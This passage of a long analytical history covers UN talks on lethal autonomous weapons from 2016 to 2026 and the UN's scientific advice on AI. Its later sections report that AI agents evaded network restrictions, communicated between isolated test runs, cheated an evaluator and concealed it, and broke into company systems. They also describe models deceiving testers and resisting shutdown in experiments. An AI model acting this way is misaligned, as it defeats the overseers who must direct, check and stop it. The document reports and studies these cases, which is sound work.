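Walsh came to Geneva as part of the campaign's delegation. On Thursday 15 December he spoke at a lunchtime side event with Wareham, Jonathan Freirich of the World Council of Churches and Jody Williams, the Nobel laureate who had spoken up after Arkin and Sharkey's debate in 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2016), the flyer for the event, advertised an explanation of why a ban was needed at once. By then almost every delegation had declared support for the group, and none of the proposals before the conference was for a ban. The event may have been useful for publicity and for later years, but it came too late to have much influence on the decision.

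### Why Russia did not block the decision

Wareham writes that Russia objected to every proposal for action at the conference except one on improvised explosive devices, and that it argued states should concentrate on getting more countries to join the CCW and on carrying out its existing rules. Russia held out on autonomous weapons until Janjua was about to bring down the gavel. The Russian delegate then said that a formal group was still "premature" and unlikely to add much, but that it was not in the traditions of Russian foreign policy to block arms control discussions that did not directly undermine Russia's military defence. He said his delegation would "simply abstain" from making any statement against the group.

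Wareham writes that Russia gave way on Friday 16 December, when the conference adopted its final document. But the recording she cites is from Thursday afternoon, so Russia probably gave way that day.

The CCW set up the group by consensus, not by a vote, although the website Seeker ran the headline "U.N. Vote Puts 'Killer Robots' on the Agenda in 2017". Under consensus, Russia could have blocked the group by objecting, even though dozens of states wanted it. Russia only had to stay silent for the decision to pass, without agreeing to any of it.

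The possibility of that sentence had influenced the text since April. Everyone knew that a mandate to negotiate a treaty would fail, so supporters of a ban accepted a group that could recommend options. Like Russia, the United States, Israel and others preferred this and opposed a ban, but they had little need to object loudly because Russia was already doing so.

However, Russia would have been the only state to block the group, and would have done so after accepting the recommendation in April. The campaign was already saying that if the CCW failed to continue in a substantial way, supporters of a ban could begin elsewhere, and the April text left them free to do so. In another forum, Russia might have had no veto. By letting the group go ahead, it kept the subject in a forum where it could stop any result it disliked. This explanation fits Russia's actions, though Russia did not give it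 as its reason.

It could also be relaxed about weapons that it said did not exist. It was less accommodating on subjects that affected its current forces. At the preparatory meeting it had rejected a similar expert group on anti-vehicle mines, arguing that a mine the enemy could detect would be pointless. It had also opposed discussing incendiary weapons, while Human Rights Watch was attributing at least 18 incendiary attacks in Syria to the joint Syrian-Russian operation.

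Governments set up a formal process for autonomous weapons, which most of them considered a future technology. Incendiary weapons and mines were already injuring people but got only a place on the agenda of the next annual meeting, as Acheson (2016) pointed out in *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake*.

### What the members decided

The conference established an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons ..." (Decision 1 in the United Nations' record of the conference). The group was to meet for ten days in 2017, follow the April recommendations and report to the members' annual meeting that November. Ten days was twice as long as the 2016 meeting of experts, but well short of the six weeks over two years that many delegations had wanted in April. The conference made no commitment for 2018.

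The members chose Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. In April, his delegation had called other states' definitions self-serving, and it had not declared for or against a ban. Campaigners met him just before his appointment.

Wareham said the talks had now reached a level "from which negotiations can begin at any point", and she cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which had also grown out of a Group of Governmental Experts. The CCW's rules allowed such negotiations, but starting them would require a new mandate, which Russia or any other member could block.

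The members also decided separately to put science and technology on the agenda of their 2017 meeting, where they were to discuss informally how the CCW might deal with relevant developments. This could give researchers another chance to take part, though the members did not mention inviting any in their decision.

The group's first session was scheduled for 24 to 28 April 2017. A footnote made this conditional on the members meeting "all of the financial and budgetary conditions" by 1 March, and gave August dates in case they did not.

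## 2017 to 2026: the weapons talks after the 2016 decision

The new Group of Governmental Experts was due to meet in April 2017, but several CCW members had not paid their contributions, so the session was moved to August and then did not take place. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, for five of the ten days that the Review Conference had granted it.

On 21 August, the day the postponed session would have opened, Toby Walsh released a second open letter at an AI conference in Melbourne. The 116 signatories were founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind. Unlike the signatories of the 2015 letter, they wrote directly to the CCW's members, and they regretted the cancellation. They asked governments only to find a way to protect people from the dangers of autonomous weapons. Newspapers reported a call for a ban, but the word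 "ban" does not appear in the letter.

### *Slaughterbots* in Geneva

Stuart Russell came to the November meeting with *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had made with the Future of Life Institute. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed it to delegates at a side event. In the film, an executive demonstrates a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then release swarms of these drones to kill politicians and university students. Russell appears at the end and says that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined and made smaller.

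The film dramatised his 2015 argument that a small group could attack on a scale that had once required an army. Russell later recalled that Russia's ambassador dismissed it as science fiction and told him such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

Paul Scharre, who had spoken in the same session as Russell in 2015, also objected, but on other grounds. In IEEE Spectrum that December, he accepted that the components existed but doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones for killing civilians or let terrorists obtain them in quantity. He also expected defences to appear, some as simple as netting. Both men turned out to be partly right. In the war in Ukraine, factories on both sides now build small attack drones in the millions, and both armies have hung nets over roads to stop them.

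### Eleven principles, and no mandate to negotiate

Positions moved a little in 2018. In April China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. The United States had submitted a paper in March on the humanitarian benefits of the technology. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes the American claim that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Ronald Arkin had argued much the same in 2014.

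The group agreed on ten guiding principles in August 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's members adopted the list that November. Several restate existing law: humanitarian law applies to these weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and states should review new ones. Others resemble points that speakers had made in the informal talks. Under these principles, states should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons, which Iraq had raised in 2015. They should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, which Russell had assured delegates a ban would not do. They should also avoid describing the weapons in human terms, as Scharre had asked in 2014. The final principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", using the indefinite article that seven states had argued for in April 2016.

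The principles are not binding, and none contains the phrase "meaningful human control". The eleventh refers to "human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms". This wording is as open-ended as Michael Biontino's 2016 phrase "appropriate human involvement".

Supporters of a treaty sought a negotiating mandate at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Most members wanted new rules of some kind, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were among those opposed, so the attempt failed. The conference told the group to meet for ten more days, which it did in two sessions, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The group was to work out "possible measures", taking the CCW's existing protocols into account as examples, which let supporters discuss a protocol but not begin to negotiate one.

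### The forecasts of 2015 against events

Russell recalled that about three weeks after the exchange with the Russian ambassador, STM, a state-owned Turkish manufacturer, announced the Kargu, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. STM advertised that the Kargu could pick out targets by image and face recognition.

In March 2021 the UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there a year earlier. Forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating convoys with armed drones and, according to the panel, lethal autonomous weapons systems "such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

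Two months later, news reports suggested that a drone had killed people on its own for the first time. The panel had described how the weapons were programmed, but it had not said whether anyone had used that mode in a particular attack or identified anyone whom a Kargu had killed. STM's chief executive said that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. His denial is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier advertising, but the panel published no evidence, such as data from a recovered drone, that would settle the matter. The report is good evidence that an army had such a weapon in the field by 2020, but it does not establish whether the weapon chose its own targets.

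Autonomy in Ukraine is much better documented, though it is mostly limited to the last seconds of an attack. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone for the final few hundred metres, where jamming would otherwise cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The pilot still selects the target, so these drones fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ukrainian company Saker told journalists in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without human oversight, but nobody outside the company confirmed this.

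In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. This is the best-known case from Gaza, though Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each killing, but human control was hardly meaningful. Moshe Vardi had warned of this difficulty in 2015, when he doubted that anyone could say which of many steps was the decision to kill.

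In September 2026, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, an AFP report in The Express Tribune, stated as fact that countries were using weapons that could select and attack targets without a human.

Of the estimates that circulated in 2015, the open letter's "years, not decades" has proved the most accurate. Russell's colleagues had said "18 months, tops", a period that ended in October 2016, about a year before STM's announcement. Their error was small if they meant when engineers could build such a weapon, but larger if they meant regular use in war. Human Rights Watch's estimate of 20 to 30 years and the Russian ambassador's figure were both too long for a weapon like the Kargu. The British view that such weapons "may never exist" cannot be confirmed or refuted, because it concerned a machine able to understand a commander's intentions.

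Russell's forecast about scale has come half true. As he expected, the drones are cheap and factories make them in enormous numbers. But he also expected autonomy to remove the need for a person to operate each weapon, and that has mostly not happened. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said each one had its own pilot.

### The General Assembly takes up the subject

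Supporters of a treaty had kept the option of turning to other forums in 2016, and they began to do so after the failure of 2021. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Weeks later Austria brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, where no state has a veto. Austria led two more in the following years.

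| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and the United States, among others |

The full Assembly adopted all three. The first asked Guterres to collect governments' views in a report, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third urged the group in Geneva to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, which was the most important change in any country's vote.

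Representatives of 96 countries came to the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. More than sixty UN members have never joined the CCW, and for some of them the consultations were an introduction to the talks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva group, addressed part of his briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, to those "new to the process". The consultations had no power to negotiate. Like the resolutions, they mostly put pressure on the Geneva group, which continued to handle the subject.

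### The draft text, and what remains of 2015 and 2016

In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate the elements of an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a voluntary code. This was the group's first task that pointed towards a document. From 2024, in den Bosch circulated a draft, the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

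In 2015, states were divided between the campaign's "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) drew on both phrases, requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It dropped "meaningful", and UNODA lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" that two organisations held at the group's last session. Unlike either phrase, the draft also specified what control involves. Commanders would have to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and be able to switch the weapon off in time.

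Other ideas from the earlier talks are easier to trace in the draft. It included the Martens Clause, although Greece had thought in 2015 that the clause was too general to support new rules. The draft also barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through "real-time machine learning" without human intervention. Ireland had worried about such systems. Its provisions for weapons reviews and a voluntary exchange of practices were close to what Germany, Sweden and the United States had proposed.

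The draft included almost nothing of Russell's main argument. It did not mention arms races, mass production or the spread of weapons to armed groups. Its limit on the number of attacks would apply only to a single operation, so a state could comply fully and still build a million of the weapons. The omission probably had as much to do with the forum as with any judgement on the argument. Delegations could agree most easily on applications of humanitarian law, which most of them already accepted, and that law governs how armies fight, not how many weapons they own.

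The broad view of the definition prevailed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long dispute in September 2025 over whether a weapon had to "identify" its targets as well as select and attack them. Each added function narrows the definition, because a weapon that leaves that function to a person falls outside it. The final wording includes "identify" but requires none of the features that France and the United Kingdom had demanded in 2016, such as adapting to surprises or understanding a commander's reasons. It covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results if its operator does not intervene.

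An automatic United Nations transcript shows that In den Bosch put his reading on the record on 4 September 2026. He read the definition as depending on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also read it as covering systems for which people choose only a class of targets and the machine chooses within that class. On this reading the Harpy, whose operators choose radars as a class, would probably count as an autonomous weapon so long as its attack can kill someone. It would not have counted under the French or British definitions of 2016. Russell's comparison with a chess program was a better guide to the outcome than either definition.

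In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari identifies a new problem in the wording. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would exclude a weather station that merely supplies data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that the parts be "operating together". In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find, check and strike a target may differ from one attack to the next, so nobody can say beforehand what the weapon consists of. States might then have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. Andrea Omicini had described such systems to the delegates in 2015, and the drafters had still not found a satisfactory way to handle them.

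### The last week of the group, September 2026

By its final afternoon, the group had met for thirty days over three years. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether the talks would produce a result. In den Bosch stopped the clock, called delegates back for 7:30 p.m., and got consensus that night.

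That required weakening the text. The ICRC had already objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for that session, that the draft lacked a ban on weapons that target people. The draft had also lost a clause restricting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. It is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time a machine strikes it. Neither the ban nor the clause was restored. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the *Washington Post*, the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

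Türkiye, where STM builds the Kargu, joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It denied that references to control and human judgement created any new legal standard, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

When the members met the following week to prepare for the Review Conference, Austria regretted that a few delegations had deleted "important paragraphs" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) made a similar complaint but judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, called the CCW the "best possible platform" and thought discussion anywhere else counterproductive.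 Its praise for the CCW is consistent with the explanation that it had let the group go ahead in 2016 to keep the subject in a forum where it had a veto.

### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Observers include campaign groups, the ICRC and states outside the treaty.

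Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiations on a binding protocol, which they wanted to complete within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed five times as many states as the campaign's list of December 2016. The states on the earlier list, however, had all called for a ban, while the 98 also include states that are merely open to negotiating rules of some kind.

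The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The last session ran until just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, when the attempt to overcome Russia's objections failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s report. The members gave the group no mandate to negotiate a treaty. They gave it two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

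JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Swiss description of this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The wording of the group's successive tasks gives both some support:

| Decision | What the group was to do |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" |
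| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| November 2026 | "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, binding or not |

Each task came closer to writing rules than the one before, but ten years of work produced no binding rules. Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without a treaty, as Liu (2025) thought likely in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The group is now to draft the provisions and recommend a legal form for them, but any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block that recommendation.

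## 2017 to 2026: how the United Nations organised scientific advice on AI

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the weapons talks in 2017 and 2018, later ran much of the UN's work on AI. In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Gill co-led its secretariat. The panel's 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, covered digital policy in general, from internet access to privacy. The panel also wrote that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, a view many delegations in Geneva shared.

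Gill then led a research collaborative on digital health until Guterres appointed him Envoy on Technology in 2022. By the time his office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025, AI safety was back on the UN's agenda.

### Scientists before the Security Council

The Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. The outside speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

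Clark said governments could not leave AI development to companies alone, and that nobody yet had good ways of testing what the systems could do. Zeng thought existing AI only appeared intelligent, and he wanted people to keep control of all weapons that use it. He said AI carried a long-term risk of human extinction, because nobody had given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect people. Nick Bostrom had described essentially the same problem at the side event in 2015, but the Council could have acted on it.

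The Council took no decision. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a runaway horse and that people had to be able to stop it at critical moments. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyansky, doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all and thought specialists would need several years to work out what the threats were.

The Council returned to the subject in December 2024, when the United States presided. The speakers were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun expected machines to surpass human intelligence one day but had long dismissed the fear that they would wipe people out. In September 2025, under South Korea's presidency, the Council heard Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who had become one of the most prominent scientists warning about losing control of AI. The choice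 of speakers therefore affected how alarming a picture the Council got, much as it had at the expert talks in Geneva.

### The High-level Advisory Body, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. They included Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, who had founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark and others. Gill's office supported the body's work.

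The members published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. They also wanted an exchange for technical standards, a network for training people, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. They considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet, although they thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

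On 22 September 2024, days after the report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which it decided to create both the scientific panel and the dialogue. It could act this quickly because diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months and had been able to read the body's interim report since December 2023. The two proposals were also among the easiest for governments to accept, because neither required them to change a policy.

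Guterres had meanwhile revived the Scientific Advisory Board that served his predecessor from 2014 to 2016, and Bengio was a member of the new board. Unlike the earlier board, it has given advice on AI. Its paper *AI Deception* warns that tools for detecting and controlling deceptive behaviour by AI systems are not keeping pace with the risk.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel, and what they may say

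The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence.

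More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said his list followed a review by the UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and Gill's office. The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 it approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

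The complaint about transparency has some basis, since the call for candidates was public but the selection from among the 2,600 was not. A drawback of the rule on nationality is that it makes the Panel more representative of the UN's members than of the field it studies. Only four of the 40 members come from the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Bostrom are not on the Panel. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

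The Assembly asked the Panel for one report a year and allowed it to add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may assess evidence and describe what governments could do, but may not tell them what to do. The Panel must also keep to the "non-military domain".

In practice, it is hard to describe a danger without implying a remedy. A government could fairly read two statements in the Panel's first report as advice: that AI systems able to act by themselves are a change that "demands action", and that a UN platform for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers is "one promising option".

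In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke wrote that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. Oweke used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Gill's office coordinates the Panel's secretariat but does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

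### The first report, July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven fields, from health and jobs to human rights and security. The panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a computer.

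The Panel worried most about testing. Companies and governments judge whether a system is safe largely by how it behaves in tests. But some models can now recognise when they are being tested, and researchers have seen models deceive people. A model with both abilities could hide a dangerous skill during a test and use it later. If so, good results would become weaker evidence of safety as models became more capable.

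The members also described a feedback loop. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to find better methods of control. Bostrom had given a similar reason in New York for solving the control problem in advance, but he was talking about systems that nobody had built.

The cases in which models violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratory experiments. These show that a model can behave this way, but give little idea of how often one would in ordinary use. The Panel did not give a probability of catastrophe. Its report also relies in several places on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate review that Bengio led, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

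The 40 members endorsed the text as "a broad consensus" and did not expect each other to agree with every point, so the endorsement does not show whether anyone dissented on loss of control. Even so, the members included scientists from China, Russia and the United States, and the report is the first on this subject from a scientific body that the whole UN membership created.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build and train them. He feared that policies based on the report would also overlook these people. The omission matters to the risk of losing control of AI, because a model's tendency to deceive comes from how a company trained it. The Panel did discuss the companies elsewhere, and complained that checks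 on safety depend largely on their goodwill.

The members said governments face an "evidence dilemma" because clear evidence may arrive too late to use if officials wait for it. An annual report has the same problem. The Panel cited a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. By November the evaluation group METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

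### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all UN members. After a launch event in New York in September 2025, the first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The 2015 side event in New York had attracted 130 people.

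The Panel presented its report on the opening day. Introducing it the week before, Guterres had told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know", as the United Nations (2026) recorded. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they found emerging agreement in four areas:

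- AI promises a great deal for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights need protection, especially those of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Loss of control is not on the list, probably partly because most governments at the meeting represented countries with no leading AI company. The Panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. For them, lack of access to AI is already a problem, while the danger of a system escaping its makers' control originates in other countries. China's ambassador chose to speak about unequal access to AI, according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign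 Affairs. Two diplomats wrote the summary, and states did not negotiate it, so it is only a rough guide to what governments would sign.

The next session is due on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. On 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the president of the General Assembly named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because under the resolution they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities. When the Assembly then reviews the Global Digital Compact, it may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

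### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It describes what AI agents did while OpenAI was training and testing them for cybersecurity between May and July. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps.

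The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The first two are close to what Bostrom's argument required in 2015. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

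The Panel gave two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that the companies had neglected basic security, which they could fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. The break-ins are weak evidence for the second, because OpenAI was training and testing these agents for cybersecurity work. The attempt to deceive the evaluator is better evidence, because poor network security would not explain it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it pointed out that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

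It then described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems, for instance by reporting incidents and letting outsiders examine them. It presented these as options for governments, in keeping with the ban on recommendations.

### How the arrangements differ from those of 2015

| | Expert talks in Geneva, April 2015 | Side event in New York, October 2015 | Scientific Panel, 2026 |
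|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the scientists? | The chair of the meeting | The organisers | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Must they reach a common finding? | No | No | They must issue a joint report every year |
| Must states respond? | No | No | No |
| Is military AI covered? | Yes, it was the only subject | No formal limit, but the hosts' concern was crime and terrorism | No |

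The joint report is probably the most useful change. In 2015 a diplomat who found Bostrom alarming could easily find a respected scientist who disagreed with him. Now a government that wants to dismiss the Panel has to disagree with a text that 40 people from 37 countries worked out together. But the need to agree also limits what the Panel can say. Russell could tell delegates in Geneva that a ban was possible and desirable, whereas the Panel can only present the evidence.

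States are as free to ignore scientists as they were in 2015. The Panel's co-chairs may discuss their work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, but no government has to answer them, and governments do not have to try to agree on anything until the consultations planned for 2027. The weapons talks were stronger in one respect, because the delegates who questioned Russell belonged to the body that then negotiated a mandate, and his evidence could influence that decision.

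The exclusion of military AI has left a gap in the UN's scientific advice. The Panel has concluded that people cannot yet reliably control advanced AI agents, but its mandate prevents it from saying that this would matter a great deal if an army put one in charge of weapons. It even treated the malicious use of chemistry and biology by armed forces as outside its mandate. UNIDIR applied AI safety research directly to weapons in 2016, but the diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons have no standing scientific panel of their own.

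The Security Council can discuss both subjects. It heard about loss of control in September 2026 and discussed AI and drones in war on 24 November. The weapons conference in Geneva had ended three days earlier without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### How governments speak about catastrophic risk

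In the weapons talks of 2015 and 2016, China was the only state reported to have mentioned that AI might escape human control or cause extinction. Such language became acceptable among governments in November 2023, when 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park, outside the UN. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and listed problems of control among the causes.

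The General Assembly has been more cautious. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Both passed by consensus. The American text called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, a phrase broad enough for governments to support whether they fear human extinction or only faulty software. The Assembly used the phrase again when it created the Panel.

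The American position then changed. At the Council's meeting in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He objected to the UN's role, regardless of whether the danger was real.

A year later, on 23 September 2026, the Council heard from executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This was two days after the Panel's brief on the incident involving two of those companies. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Bengio told the Council that the companies themselves admit the risk of catastrophe,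 and he called for governments to license the most advanced AI. The Panel he co-chairs could not have made that recommendation under its terms.

*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States again rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance. Both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration, so they now disagreed mainly about who should act. China can support shared governance more easily in general terms than in detail, because a licensing system with outside inspection would also apply to Chinese laboratories.

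Two months later, in November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* on the website LessWrong, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

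Chinese diplomats had attributed such fears to Stephen Hawking in 2015 and 2016. *Qiushi* printed them in an analysis for Party readers, including many officials. The essay is good evidence that China's leadership wants officials to take the danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence of what China would accept in an agreement, because *Qiushi* is a theory journal with no role in the government's negotiations.

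## Whether the briefings changed what states did

AI researchers briefed diplomats in 2015, and by the end of 2016 the CCW had a formal group on autonomous weapons. That sequence alone does not show that the briefings had any effect, because campaigners, chairs and governments were also pushing for talks then. Political scientists have a theory of how experts shape agreements between states, which includes a demanding method for proving influence.

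### Haas's theory of expert influence

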